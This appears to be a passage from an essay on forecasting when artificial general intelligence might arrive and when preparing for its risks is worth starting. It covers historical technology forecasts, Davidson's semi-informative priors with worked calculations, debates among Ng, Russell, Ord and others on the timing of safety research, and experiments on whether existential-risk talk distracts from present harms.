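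Research effort alone is also a poor guide to timing, though it does change from year to year. European alchemists worked for centuries, often with rich patrons, to turn other metals into gold. Their goal was physically possible, since physicists have made minute amounts of gold in particle accelerators. But the alchemists had no chance of reaching it, because chemical reactions do not change the nucleus of an atom. They had no way of knowing this, and could easily have mistaken their improvements in distilling and purifying substances for progress towards gold.

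### Flight, fission and fusion

Leonardo da Vinci studied birds and drew machines with flapping wings in the late fifteenth century, and in 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a craft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion. On 9 October 1903, after another inventor's test failed, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. Orville Wright flew for twelve seconds on 17 December that year. Even Wilbur Wright had misjudged the timing, and later confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years.

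In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds, because physicists transformed nuclei by firing particles at them, nearly all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If a nucleus hit by one neutron gave off two, those could hit further nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself.

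Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, and he spent years investigating the wrong ones. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. The team had no existence proof. A natural reactor had run in a uranium deposit in Gabon about two billion years earlier, but nobody discovered its traces until 1972.

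Fusion is physically possible, since it powers the sun. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that the sun gets its energy by turning hydrogen into helium. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California obtained about 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fuel capsule after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. However, the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, and no power station runs on fusion yet.

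A single counterexample refutes a general rule, even if someone picked it for that purpose. Fusion refutes the rule that a technology will come soon if the process already occurs in nature and governments pay for the research. Flight and fission refute the rule that a technology is far off if respected people dismiss it. But these are famous cases, which anyone can pick to suit a conclusion, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a possible technology arrives within, say, fifty years of the first serious attempt. That would require a list of all such attempts, including the forgotten failures.

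Fission is also a good test of Floridi's demand for evidence from the field itself. By the spring of 1939, physicists had measured that a splitting uranium nucleus releases two or more neutrons, and they could start to calculate what a reactor would need. This is the sort of evidence Floridi asks for, and it changed the question from whether a reactor could be built to how to build one. In September 1933 there was no comparable evidence, and a person applying his standard would have dismissed the reactor as implausible, although it was nine years away. Floridi is right to ask for technical evidence before accepting a date, but he goes too far when he concludes from its absence that superintelligence is implausible.

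### Where "before long" comes from

David Chalmers tried to get from possibility to a time by explicit steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that there will be human-level AI "before long", unless something he calls a defeater intervenes. Defeaters are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He supports the claim with two separate arguments. One is about emulation, which means simulating the brain closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour:

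1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

The other is about evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.

In each argument, "before long" first appears in line 2, so the date depends entirely on the support for that line. For emulation, Chalmers supports it with a claim close to Deutsch's universality, which gives no timescale, and with the steady progress of science in understanding and simulating living things. The date therefore comes only from a judgement about how fast neuroscience and computing will advance.

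Chalmers argues that people should be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they can use their own intelligence while natural selection has no foresight. He does not estimate how much faster. Nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years, and to repeat a billion years of evolution in 300 years, people would have to work more than three million times as fast. They might manage it, since much of that billion years went on things other than intelligence.

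Chalmers can leave the question open because he uses "before long" to mean "within centuries". He lists bolder predictions by others. The statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, though he later disowned that prediction. Chalmers thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close to finding them. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

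Chalmers relied on the longer period when he later replied to his commentators. The critic Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers answered that people should be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters in the brain's structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that "these seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". He told another critic, the engineer Igor Aleksander, that the gap between existing AI and human-level AI might cast doubt on predictions of years or decades, but hardly on a prediction of centuries.

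That is a fair defence, and it makes the argument hard to refute. But it also makes the conclusion much less useful for planning, because "within centuries" is true whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2290.

### The luck that observers cannot see

Another weakness of the argument from evolution is its assumption that if evolution produced intelligence, then intelligence cannot be extremely hard to find. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. In one, human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of those planets. Under either hypothesis, everyone able to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did.

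The situation resembles a club that admits only lottery winners. Its members would see only winners around them whether the odds of winning were one in ten or one in a billion. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. The brain still proves that general intelligence is physically possible, but its existence may be no evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Brain emulation avoids this problem because it would copy a finished brain rather than repeat the search that produced it. Partly for this reason, Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

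How much the effect matters depends on a disputed question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know the setup and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. Heads would certainly have put you in the first ten rooms, but tails gave you only a one in a hundred chance, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels that difference exactly, so heads and tails are equally likely.

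The two assumptions give different results when applied to evolution. If you are a random pick from all evolved intelligent beings, learning that intelligence evolved on your planet doesn't favor either hypothesis, because it is true of all such beings on both. If you add the self-indication assumption, the hypothesis that intelligence is easy becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the alternative, since it would produce that many more observers like you. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a factor of this size would overwhelm even very strong evidence to the contrary. They add that anyone who accepts the assumption and gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain of it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the assumption, but it is a weak basis for a forecast, because hardly any biological discovery could overturn the conclusion it leads to about biology.

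Evidence from other species avoids this problem. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently of our lineage. Crows and elephants are also impressively clever. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were intelligent, so Shulman and Bostrom count the octopuses' abilities as evidence that such abilities are not very hard to evolve.

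Shulman and Bostrom also describe the limits of this evidence. All these animals inherited nerve cells from that common ancestor, and nerve cells may have been the lucky step. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so there may be another hard step between a crow and a person. They conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, and should therefore raise confidence in human-level AI. But it does not rule out that intelligence is extremely rare.

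Even if intelligence evolved easily, that would not give a date for artificial general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power that engineers would need to rerun the evolution of nervous systems within a year. They assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time over a billion years, and calculated a requirement of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could do 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would bring about fifteen tenfold increases, just enough to reach the bottom of the range.

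Simulating evolution could take far less computation if engineers selected directly for intelligence, since much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they have no good basis for choosing. At 6.7 years for each power of ten, the difference between 5 and 25 powers of ten is more than 130 years.

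### Estimating a date from effort and failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much work has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI being built in the years ahead. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

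A traditional answer uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is initially assumed to be equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. Davidson calculates a chance of about 20 per cent by the end of 2036.

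He rejects this figure because the rule would also have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Someone in 1956 would have known that ambitious projects seldom succeed so quickly.

Davidson therefore lets the user choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year, before there is any record of failure. Call it 1/*N*. In the simplest version of his model, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of failing next year is then (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). For the year after that, it is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of failing in all of the next *m* years comes to (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), and the rest is the chance of at least one success:

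chance of AGI within *m* years = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* = 300, Davidson's central choice, and 70 failed years since 1956, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent. With *N* = 50, it is 10/129, or about 7.8 per cent. Davidson's own figures for the sixteen years from 2020 to 2036 are 4.2 per cent and 12 per cent respectively.

These results differ only because of the choice of *N*, and that choice implies a forecast. The model gives an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years, so choosing *N* = 50 implies that in 1956 it would have been reasonable to give AGI even odds of arriving by 2005. With *N* = 300, the corresponding year is 2255. The record of failure also corrects a bad choice slowly. Seventy years of failure cut the yearly chance from 1/50 to 1/120, but only from 1/300 to 1/370, because a person who expected centuries of work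 learns little from seven decades without success.

Davidson chose *N* by comparing AGI with four other kinds of achievement, and he calls all four comparisons weak. He thinks the most relevant is technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but like flight and fission they are all successes, so he tries to adjust for the missing failures. He also considers how often a technology has transformed work and society, which suggests that *N* should be above 130. Well-known mathematical conjectures suggest about 170, though he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. His preferred range for *N* is 100 to 1,000, and the answer varies by a factor of about six across that range.

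Counting calendar years also gives the same weight to a year when a handful of people worked on AI as to a year when many thousands did. So Davidson tries defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He sets the chance for each trial so that a field growing at a typical 4.3 per cent a year would get the same forecast as before. He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research has grown by about 11 per cent a year, so it gets through roughly two and a half times as many trials each year as a typical field.

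A year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 70 years of failure become 175, and the ten years ahead become 25. For *N* = 300, the chance rises from 2.6 per cent to 25/499, or about 5 per cent. The same calculation for other values of *N* gives:

| *N* | Year with even odds, as seen from 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, counting years | Chance in the next ten years, counting research effort |
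|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2005 | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 2055 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| 300 | 2255 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 2955 | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The increase is proportionally larger when *N* is large. Faster research adds to both past failures and future attempts, but someone who expected a very long search gives the past failures little weight.

Davidson also counted trials by computing power, with one trial for every 1 per cent increase in the largest amount used to train a single system. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he counted years, 8 per cent when he counted research effort and 15 per cent when he counted computing power. The computing power estimate was the highest partly because he expected the amount used in the largest training run to grow very fast, and partly because he gave half the weight to versions in which the relevant trials began only recently.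 After combining the methods and allowing a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on about 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent.

The simple model treats research as a series of identical trials, though success was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson also tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chances of success were much lower at first, but after some fifty years they came within a factor of about two of the simple model's. This holds only because the person in isolation does not know how many steps remain. The method deliberately excludes evidence of how close existing systems are to AGI, which Davidson acknowledges is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021 he thought that such evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years. Evidence from the systems of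 2026 might well raise it.

Despite these limits, the formula is a useful check on confident claims. If somebody agrees with Floridi and puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years below one in a thousand, counting calendar years gives an *N* of more than 9,900. In 1956 they would therefore have had to expect nearly ten thousand years of research before the chance of success reached 50 per cent. Pointing out that "could" is a weak word does not support such a strong claim about how hard the problem is. At the other extreme, even Laplace's rule, with its absurd 50 per cent for the first year, now gives only about 12 per cent for the next ten years. Anyone who thinks that AGI will probably arrive within a decade has to rely on something other than its possibility and the number of years people have spent trying.

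## When a future danger is worth acting on now

If nobody can reliably predict when AGI will arrive, anyone who wants to prepare for it has to decide when to start without knowing that date. Two computer scientists have made comparisons that lead to opposite choices. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu, compared dangerous AI to overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2014 newspaper article with Hawking, compared it to an asteroid heading for Earth.

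### Mars and the asteroid

In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that overpopulation might be a serious problem on Mars hundreds of years from now, once people have colonised it, but that it is "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The translation programs of the time had processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He worried more about machines taking jobs.

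The comparison combines a claim about time with a claim about usefulness. Ng thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he also said he did not know how to work on it productively. Either claim could be true without the other. In 1900, physicists could have done nothing for nuclear reactor safety even if somebody had told them that the first reactor would run in 1942, because nobody had discovered the nucleus. But a forester can usefully plant oaks today for timber needed in 150 years.

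Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to worry depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger comes. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start on a defence at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how much time they needed. Russell also thinks that Ng's comparison is misleading because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already put huge resources into more capable AI. He prefers to compare this work to a plan to move the human race to Mars that ignores what people will breathe, drink or eat there.

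But the asteroid differs from AGI in ways that favour Russell. The collision is certain and its date is known. Astronomers could estimate the asteroid's mass and path, so engineers would know what they had to deflect. For AGI, the likelihood, the date and the usefulness of early work are all in dispute. AGI is easier to deal with in one respect, at least in principle, because unlike the asteroid, it will come only if somebody builds it.

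### The cost of starting late

A simple calculation quantifies Russell's point about preparation time. If preparing for AGI takes *L* years, delaying the start by *d* years matters only if AGI arrives between *L* and *L* + *d* years from now. Before that period, even preparation started today would be unfinished, and after it, even the delayed preparation would be complete. The delay therefore increases the probability of being unprepared by the probability that AGI arrives in that period.

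Davidson's formula from the previous section gives this probability. With *N* = 300 and 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI within *m* years is *m*/(369 + *m*). If preparation takes 15 years and starts today, the chance that AGI arrives first is 15/384, or 3.9 per cent. If it starts ten years late, the chance is 25/394, or 6.3 per cent. The delay adds about 2.4 percentage points. Other inputs give these results:

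| *N* | Years of preparation (*L*) | Years of delay (*d*) | AGI comes first, starting now | AGI comes first, starting late | Added exposure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 10 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 2.4 |
| 300 | 2 | 10 | 0.5% | 3.1% | 2.6 |
| 300 | 50 | 10 | 11.9% | 14.0% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 15 | 10 | 11.2% | 17.4% | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 10 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 0.9 |
| 9,900 | 15 | 10 | 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.1 |

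In Davidson's model, AGI is almost as likely to arrive in one year as in the next, so each year of delay adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance that it arrives before people are ready, whether preparation takes two years or fifty. A longer preparation mainly increases the risk that remains even if people start now. By contrast, if an asteroid were due in 43 years and a defence took 20, people could safely wait 23 years, but waiting a 24th would be fatal. Russell's argument about lead time is therefore decisive when the date is known, but for AGI the chance of arrival in each year matters more.

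That chance is much higher on forecasts that also use evidence about existing systems. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, with a median date of 2038. By "transformative" he means roughly that the AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that it doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. On this forecast, delaying a five-year programme by seven years raises the chance that it finishes too late from 20 to 50 per cent.

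Whether a delay is acceptable also depends on how much harm preparation could prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites a survey in which the median expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 5%. Suppose that outcome is human extinction, and that timely preparation would remove a tenth of the danger. With *N* = 300, a ten-year delay then adds 2.4% × 5% × 10%, or about one in 8,200, to the chance of extinction. With a world population of eight billion, that is about a million expected deaths.

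Suppose that starting today means paying 300 researchers for ten additional years, at $500,000 a year each including their computers. That would cost $1.5 billion, or about $1,500 for each expected death prevented. Governments of rich countries commonly accept safety rules that cost several million dollars per death prevented. At a limit of $10 million, the research would be worth its cost if it prevented only 150 expected deaths. The estimate of a million expected deaths prevented would therefore have to be about 6,500 times smaller before waiting became the better choice.

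Expecting AGI later does not easily reduce the benefit by such a factor. Raising *N* from 300 to 9,900, which puts AGI thousands of years away, reduces the benefit only about 24 times. But if early research is useless, its benefit is zero and waiting is better whatever the date. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is better if preparation would remove less than about 1/65,000 of the danger. Ng's case against research therefore depends mostly on his claim that nobody can do anything useful yet, and much less on his claim about AGI being hundreds of years away.

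The dollar figures and the one-tenth are only illustrations, and the rule also treats half-finished preparation as worthless. McAleese's guesses can be used to test this simplification. He put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent if superintelligent AI had appeared in 2022, and guessed that each year of research would remove one percentage point, so the work would take about fifty years. Again using *N* = 300, a ten-year delay adds about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if every year of work reduces the risk, and 1.0 if only finished work does. The simplification makes little difference here, though McAleese describes his figures as very uncertain.

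### The case for waiting

The calculation so far assumes that money can hire extra researchers today without taking any from the future, and that their work will be as useful as work done later. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) explains why early work might be much less useful. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and Ord writes that people are nearsighted about them because the form of a distant danger is hard to make out.

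Ord imagined a researcher who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose an unimportant part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more than research. If she had waited, she would have known more and had better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

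Even a small gain in effectiveness can justify waiting if there is only one team and it can do the work only once. With *N* = 300, a 15-year project has a 96.1 per cent chance of finishing before AGI if it starts now, and a 93.7 per cent chance if it starts in ten years. Waiting is better if it makes the work just 2.6 per cent more effective. So if AGI is probably centuries away, Ng can be right to put off direct research even if some useful research is possible. On Ord's 2026 forecast, putting off a five-year project for seven years reduces its chance of finishing in time from 80 to 50 per cent, so the wait has to make the work at least 60 per cent more effective to be worthwhile.

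In 2014, Ord still favored some early work. He thought an hour spent recruiting others might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Training, raising money and working out which problems matter most also have more effect when done early, and their results remain useful if the danger takes a different form than expected. He guessed such efforts could be worth ten times as much early as late. He also made an exception for technical research that shows whether a risk is credible or persuades other academics to take the subject seriously.

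Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Adding people to such work at the last moment does not help much. Ord said he was least sure of this consideration, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied that nearsightedness is only one consideration. Only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, while many others will be able to prepare for AI that comes late. Less safety work will also have been done if AI comes soon, so each additional year of work is likely to matter more. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises by about the same amount each time the total work doubles. On that assumption, an extra researcher-year raises the chance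 about ten times as much when the total is 100 researcher-years as when it is 1,000.

He compared safety work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for three factors:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work aimed at early arrival was 1.5 times as relevant, because researchers could foresee the problem better.
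- Late arrival would leave time for ten times as much work in total.

Multiplying these medians gives 3.3, so the direct effect of extra work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as that of extra work aimed at late arrival. In a second model, where any work attracts more work afterwards, work aimed at late arrival was instead about one and a half times as valuable.

The guesses varied so much that neither result is firm. Work on early arrival is about an eighth as valuable as work on late arrival if the lowest guess for each factor is right, and about 150 times as valuable if the highest is right. But the models support Cotton-Barratt's main conclusion that people should not neglect an early arrival merely because a late one is more likely.

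Ord's argument for postponing direct research has also weakened. In 2014 he relied on surveys in which experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. His median estimate of 2038 leaves twelve years. The postponed research now has to happen soon if it is to be ready by then.

Even so, Ord thinks that people working on AI risk undervalue slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence. If there is a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that transformative AI arrives early.

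### Waiting for a sign

Anyone who plans to start later needs a way to know when to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no sign of approaching AGI will be clear enough for people to agree on it. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Students who were alone reported it 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10 per cent of the time.

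Yudkowsky thinks that the students in groups were afraid of looking foolish, and that each took the others' calm as a reason to stay calm. A fire alarm, though often false, lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. He expects many signs that AGI is coming but no equivalent of a fire alarm, since experts will dispute what each sign means until an AGI is running.

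Yudkowsky gave several reasons for this. Researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work is with present tools, even though better tools will soon make the same work easy. They also lack a clear idea of what is coming. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive achievement that they were confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named tasks. He also cited a survey that asked researchers when there would be an even chance of full automation. Those asked about machines doing every task gave a combined answer of 44 years, while those asked about machines doing every occupation gave 121 years.

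Fission shows how short the warning can be, even when the sign is excellent. Fermi's reactor started up less than four years after physicists measured the extra neutrons from splitting uranium. If preparing for reactors had taken 15 years, preparations that began at the time of the measurement would have finished more than a decade late. This is a serious problem for Floridi's policy of waiting for evidence from the field itself, unless he can show that useful preparation would take only two or three years.

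Events since 2017 have only partly matched Yudkowsky's expectation that forecasts would stay about as unclear as they were until very near the end. Forecasters responded to new systems. The Forethought essay reproduces a chart in which the average forecast of the time until AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. But people still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is already an AGI.

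Ord compares the arrival of artificial general intelligence to hikers climbing into a cloud. The mist thickens gradually, so they cannot say at which step they entered. He expects uncertainty about the date to last until it is too late for anything but a hasty response, and he warns against using it as an excuse to believe whichever date is convenient. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting within a year cannot plan as if it will not erupt, even though that is more likely.

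Yudkowsky's argument works better against waiting for consensus than against waiting at all. A government or a charity can choose its own trigger in advance, such as a system passing a particular test, and act on it whether or not anybody else agrees. But a trigger is useful only if it comes early enough, and the two years in OpenAI's charter would be too short for most of the work Ord describes. The lack of an alarm also doesn't show that there is anything useful to do now. Yudkowsky says people who doubt that there is should spend a couple of hours every six months on the best scheme they can devise, and publish it even if it is not good enough.

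### When a probability is too small to matter

The estimate of a million expected deaths came from multiplying a small probability by a very large loss. Critics object that this kind of multiplication could justify almost anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth betting on. In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward. You think the chance he is telling the truth is one in a trillion. He then raises the promised reward until, multiplied by one in a trillion, it is worth more than the wallet, but handing the wallet over still seems foolish.

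The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle seems open to the mugging objection. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, and says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. But he thinks it does not apply to AI at present, because leading researchers give probabilities of disaster that are very far from tiny.

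Price takes his examples of acceptable risk from flight. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price offers this last figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the whole species.

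The one in 8,200 chance from the earlier illustration is more than a thousand times higher than Price's limit. Dividing it among 300 researchers over ten years gives each year of one person's work about a one in 25 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Such a small chance is normal in safety work, even if it sounds like a mugger's probability, because a single inspection of an aircraft very rarely prevents a crash. A government deciding whether to pay for inspections considers what they achieve together, and the same reasoning applies to a research programme.

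No particular number separates small probabilities from negligible ones, but the source of an estimate matters. The mugger's offer becomes attractive only because he keeps raising the reward, and a larger promise should make him harder to believe. Estimates of the chance of AGI in the next decade are based on the research record and the abilities of existing systems, and describing a worse disaster does not raise them. An argument about AI resembles the mugger's if the person making it concedes that the probability is tiny and relies on the size of the loss, for instance by counting trillions of people who might live in the future. The figure of a million expected deaths included only people alive today.

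A critic can still object that the 5 per cent is only a guess. Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough judgements by experts. This is only partly convincing. As Price acknowledges, the engineers who warned against the launch had worked on the part that failed, whereas nobody has examined a superintelligent machine. Still, weak evidence is a reason to doubt very low probabilities as well as high ones. A lack of data cannot justify the extraordinary confidence a sceptic would need to put the danger below one in 10 million.

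Under Price's principle, modest responses such as research are easy to justify, but some others are not. Stopping the development of AI would have serious drawbacks, some of them also matters of life and death. McAleese argues that postponing superintelligent AI gives researchers more time but leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. He calculates that a year's delay adds only about one in a million to the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Engineered diseases and other new technologies may be a stronger reason against delay.

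### Whether future dangers distract from present ones

Attention is limited, just as money is. Price quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that calls talk of an AI doomsday a magician's sleight of hand, which draws attention away from real problems. If that is true, even inexpensive research on AGI could do serious harm that its budget doesn't show, because discussion of it would reduce concern about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

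Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the texts in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

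The participants then rated statements about existential dangers, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how serious it would be. In the third experiment, which measured all of these, people rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, even after reading about existential threats.

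The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause existential danger by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rating of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

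One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the seriousness of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance of 0.05. The effect did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

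This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms, at least not straight away. It is weaker evidence about budgets and legislation. Participants could rate both kinds of danger highly without choosing between them, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has one afternoon less for biased software. The experiments also measured opinions after participants read a few headlines, whereas politicians and journalists have heard such warnings for years.

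Talk of extinction may also worry most people too little to displace their other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and want to mobilise the public, but research on AGI does not require public mobilisation.

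## Mathematical definitions of a general intelligence, and why they are not designs

Ng doubted that anybody could do useful research on a machine whose design is unknown. Chess programmers faced a milder version of this problem, because long before they had a strong program, they could say exactly what perfect play was and how a large enough computer would find it. Several researchers have tried to do the same for general intelligence.

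### Perfect play in chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside. He was right about the automaton, but he thought that no calculating machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows from the last by necessity and chess moves do not. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every legal move and every reply, continuing to the end of every possible game. Then it would work backwards from the final positions, assuming that each player always makes their best move.

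In practice, this method would take far too long. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game can be played in about 10¹²⁰ ways. A computer that checked one of these every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the positions by rough rules, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook five.

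In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. It examined 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*. At that speed, calculating perfect play would still have taken more than 10¹⁰⁰ years. Programmers knew this full calculation was what they were approximating, but it was never a design for a practical machine, and even knowing their goal, they took 47 years to beat the champion.

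### AIXI

The closest equivalent for general intelligence is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by Marcus Hutter, Legg's co-author. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter points out that with unlimited computing power, playing perfect chess would be trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. He offers AIXI as a definition that covers all of these problems.

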